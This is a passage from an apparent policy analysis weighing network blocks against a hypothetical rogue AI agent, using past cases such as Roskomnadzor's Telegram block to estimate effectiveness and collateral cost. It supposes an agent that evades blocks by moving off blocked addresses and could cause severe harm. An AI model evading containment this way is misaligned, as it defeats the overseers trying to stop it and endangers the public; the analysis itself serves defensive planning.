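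The earlier cases help estimate two of the four quantities, r and C. They show that r can be close to zero when a target moves faster than the block, and that it is often higher when a host or registry cooperates. They also show whose losses make up C and how to identify many of those people in advance, although nobody has reliably estimated the total damage in money for any of the big cases. A planner can at least reject estimates of C that count only the websites at the blocked addresses, since payment systems, email and software licences have failed too.

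The cases contain almost no information about p or H. How often ASIC or LaLiga hit the wrong websites does not help judge whether a report of a rogue agent is true. Judging that requires evidence from the affected machines and from the companies that run AI models. Estimating H requires tests of what the agent can do and knowledge of which systems it has reached. Two planners who agree about Spain and Telegram could still disagree about a shutdown, because one thinks the agent could cause a few days of disruption and the other thinks it could kill millions of people.

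While a block is in force, C keeps growing and r falls as the agent leaves the blocked addresses, so responders should repeat the calculation every few hours. By its own account, Roskomnadzor kept millions of Amazon addresses blocked long after Telegram had stopped using them. By then r was practically zero, so no plausible value of H could have justified the block.
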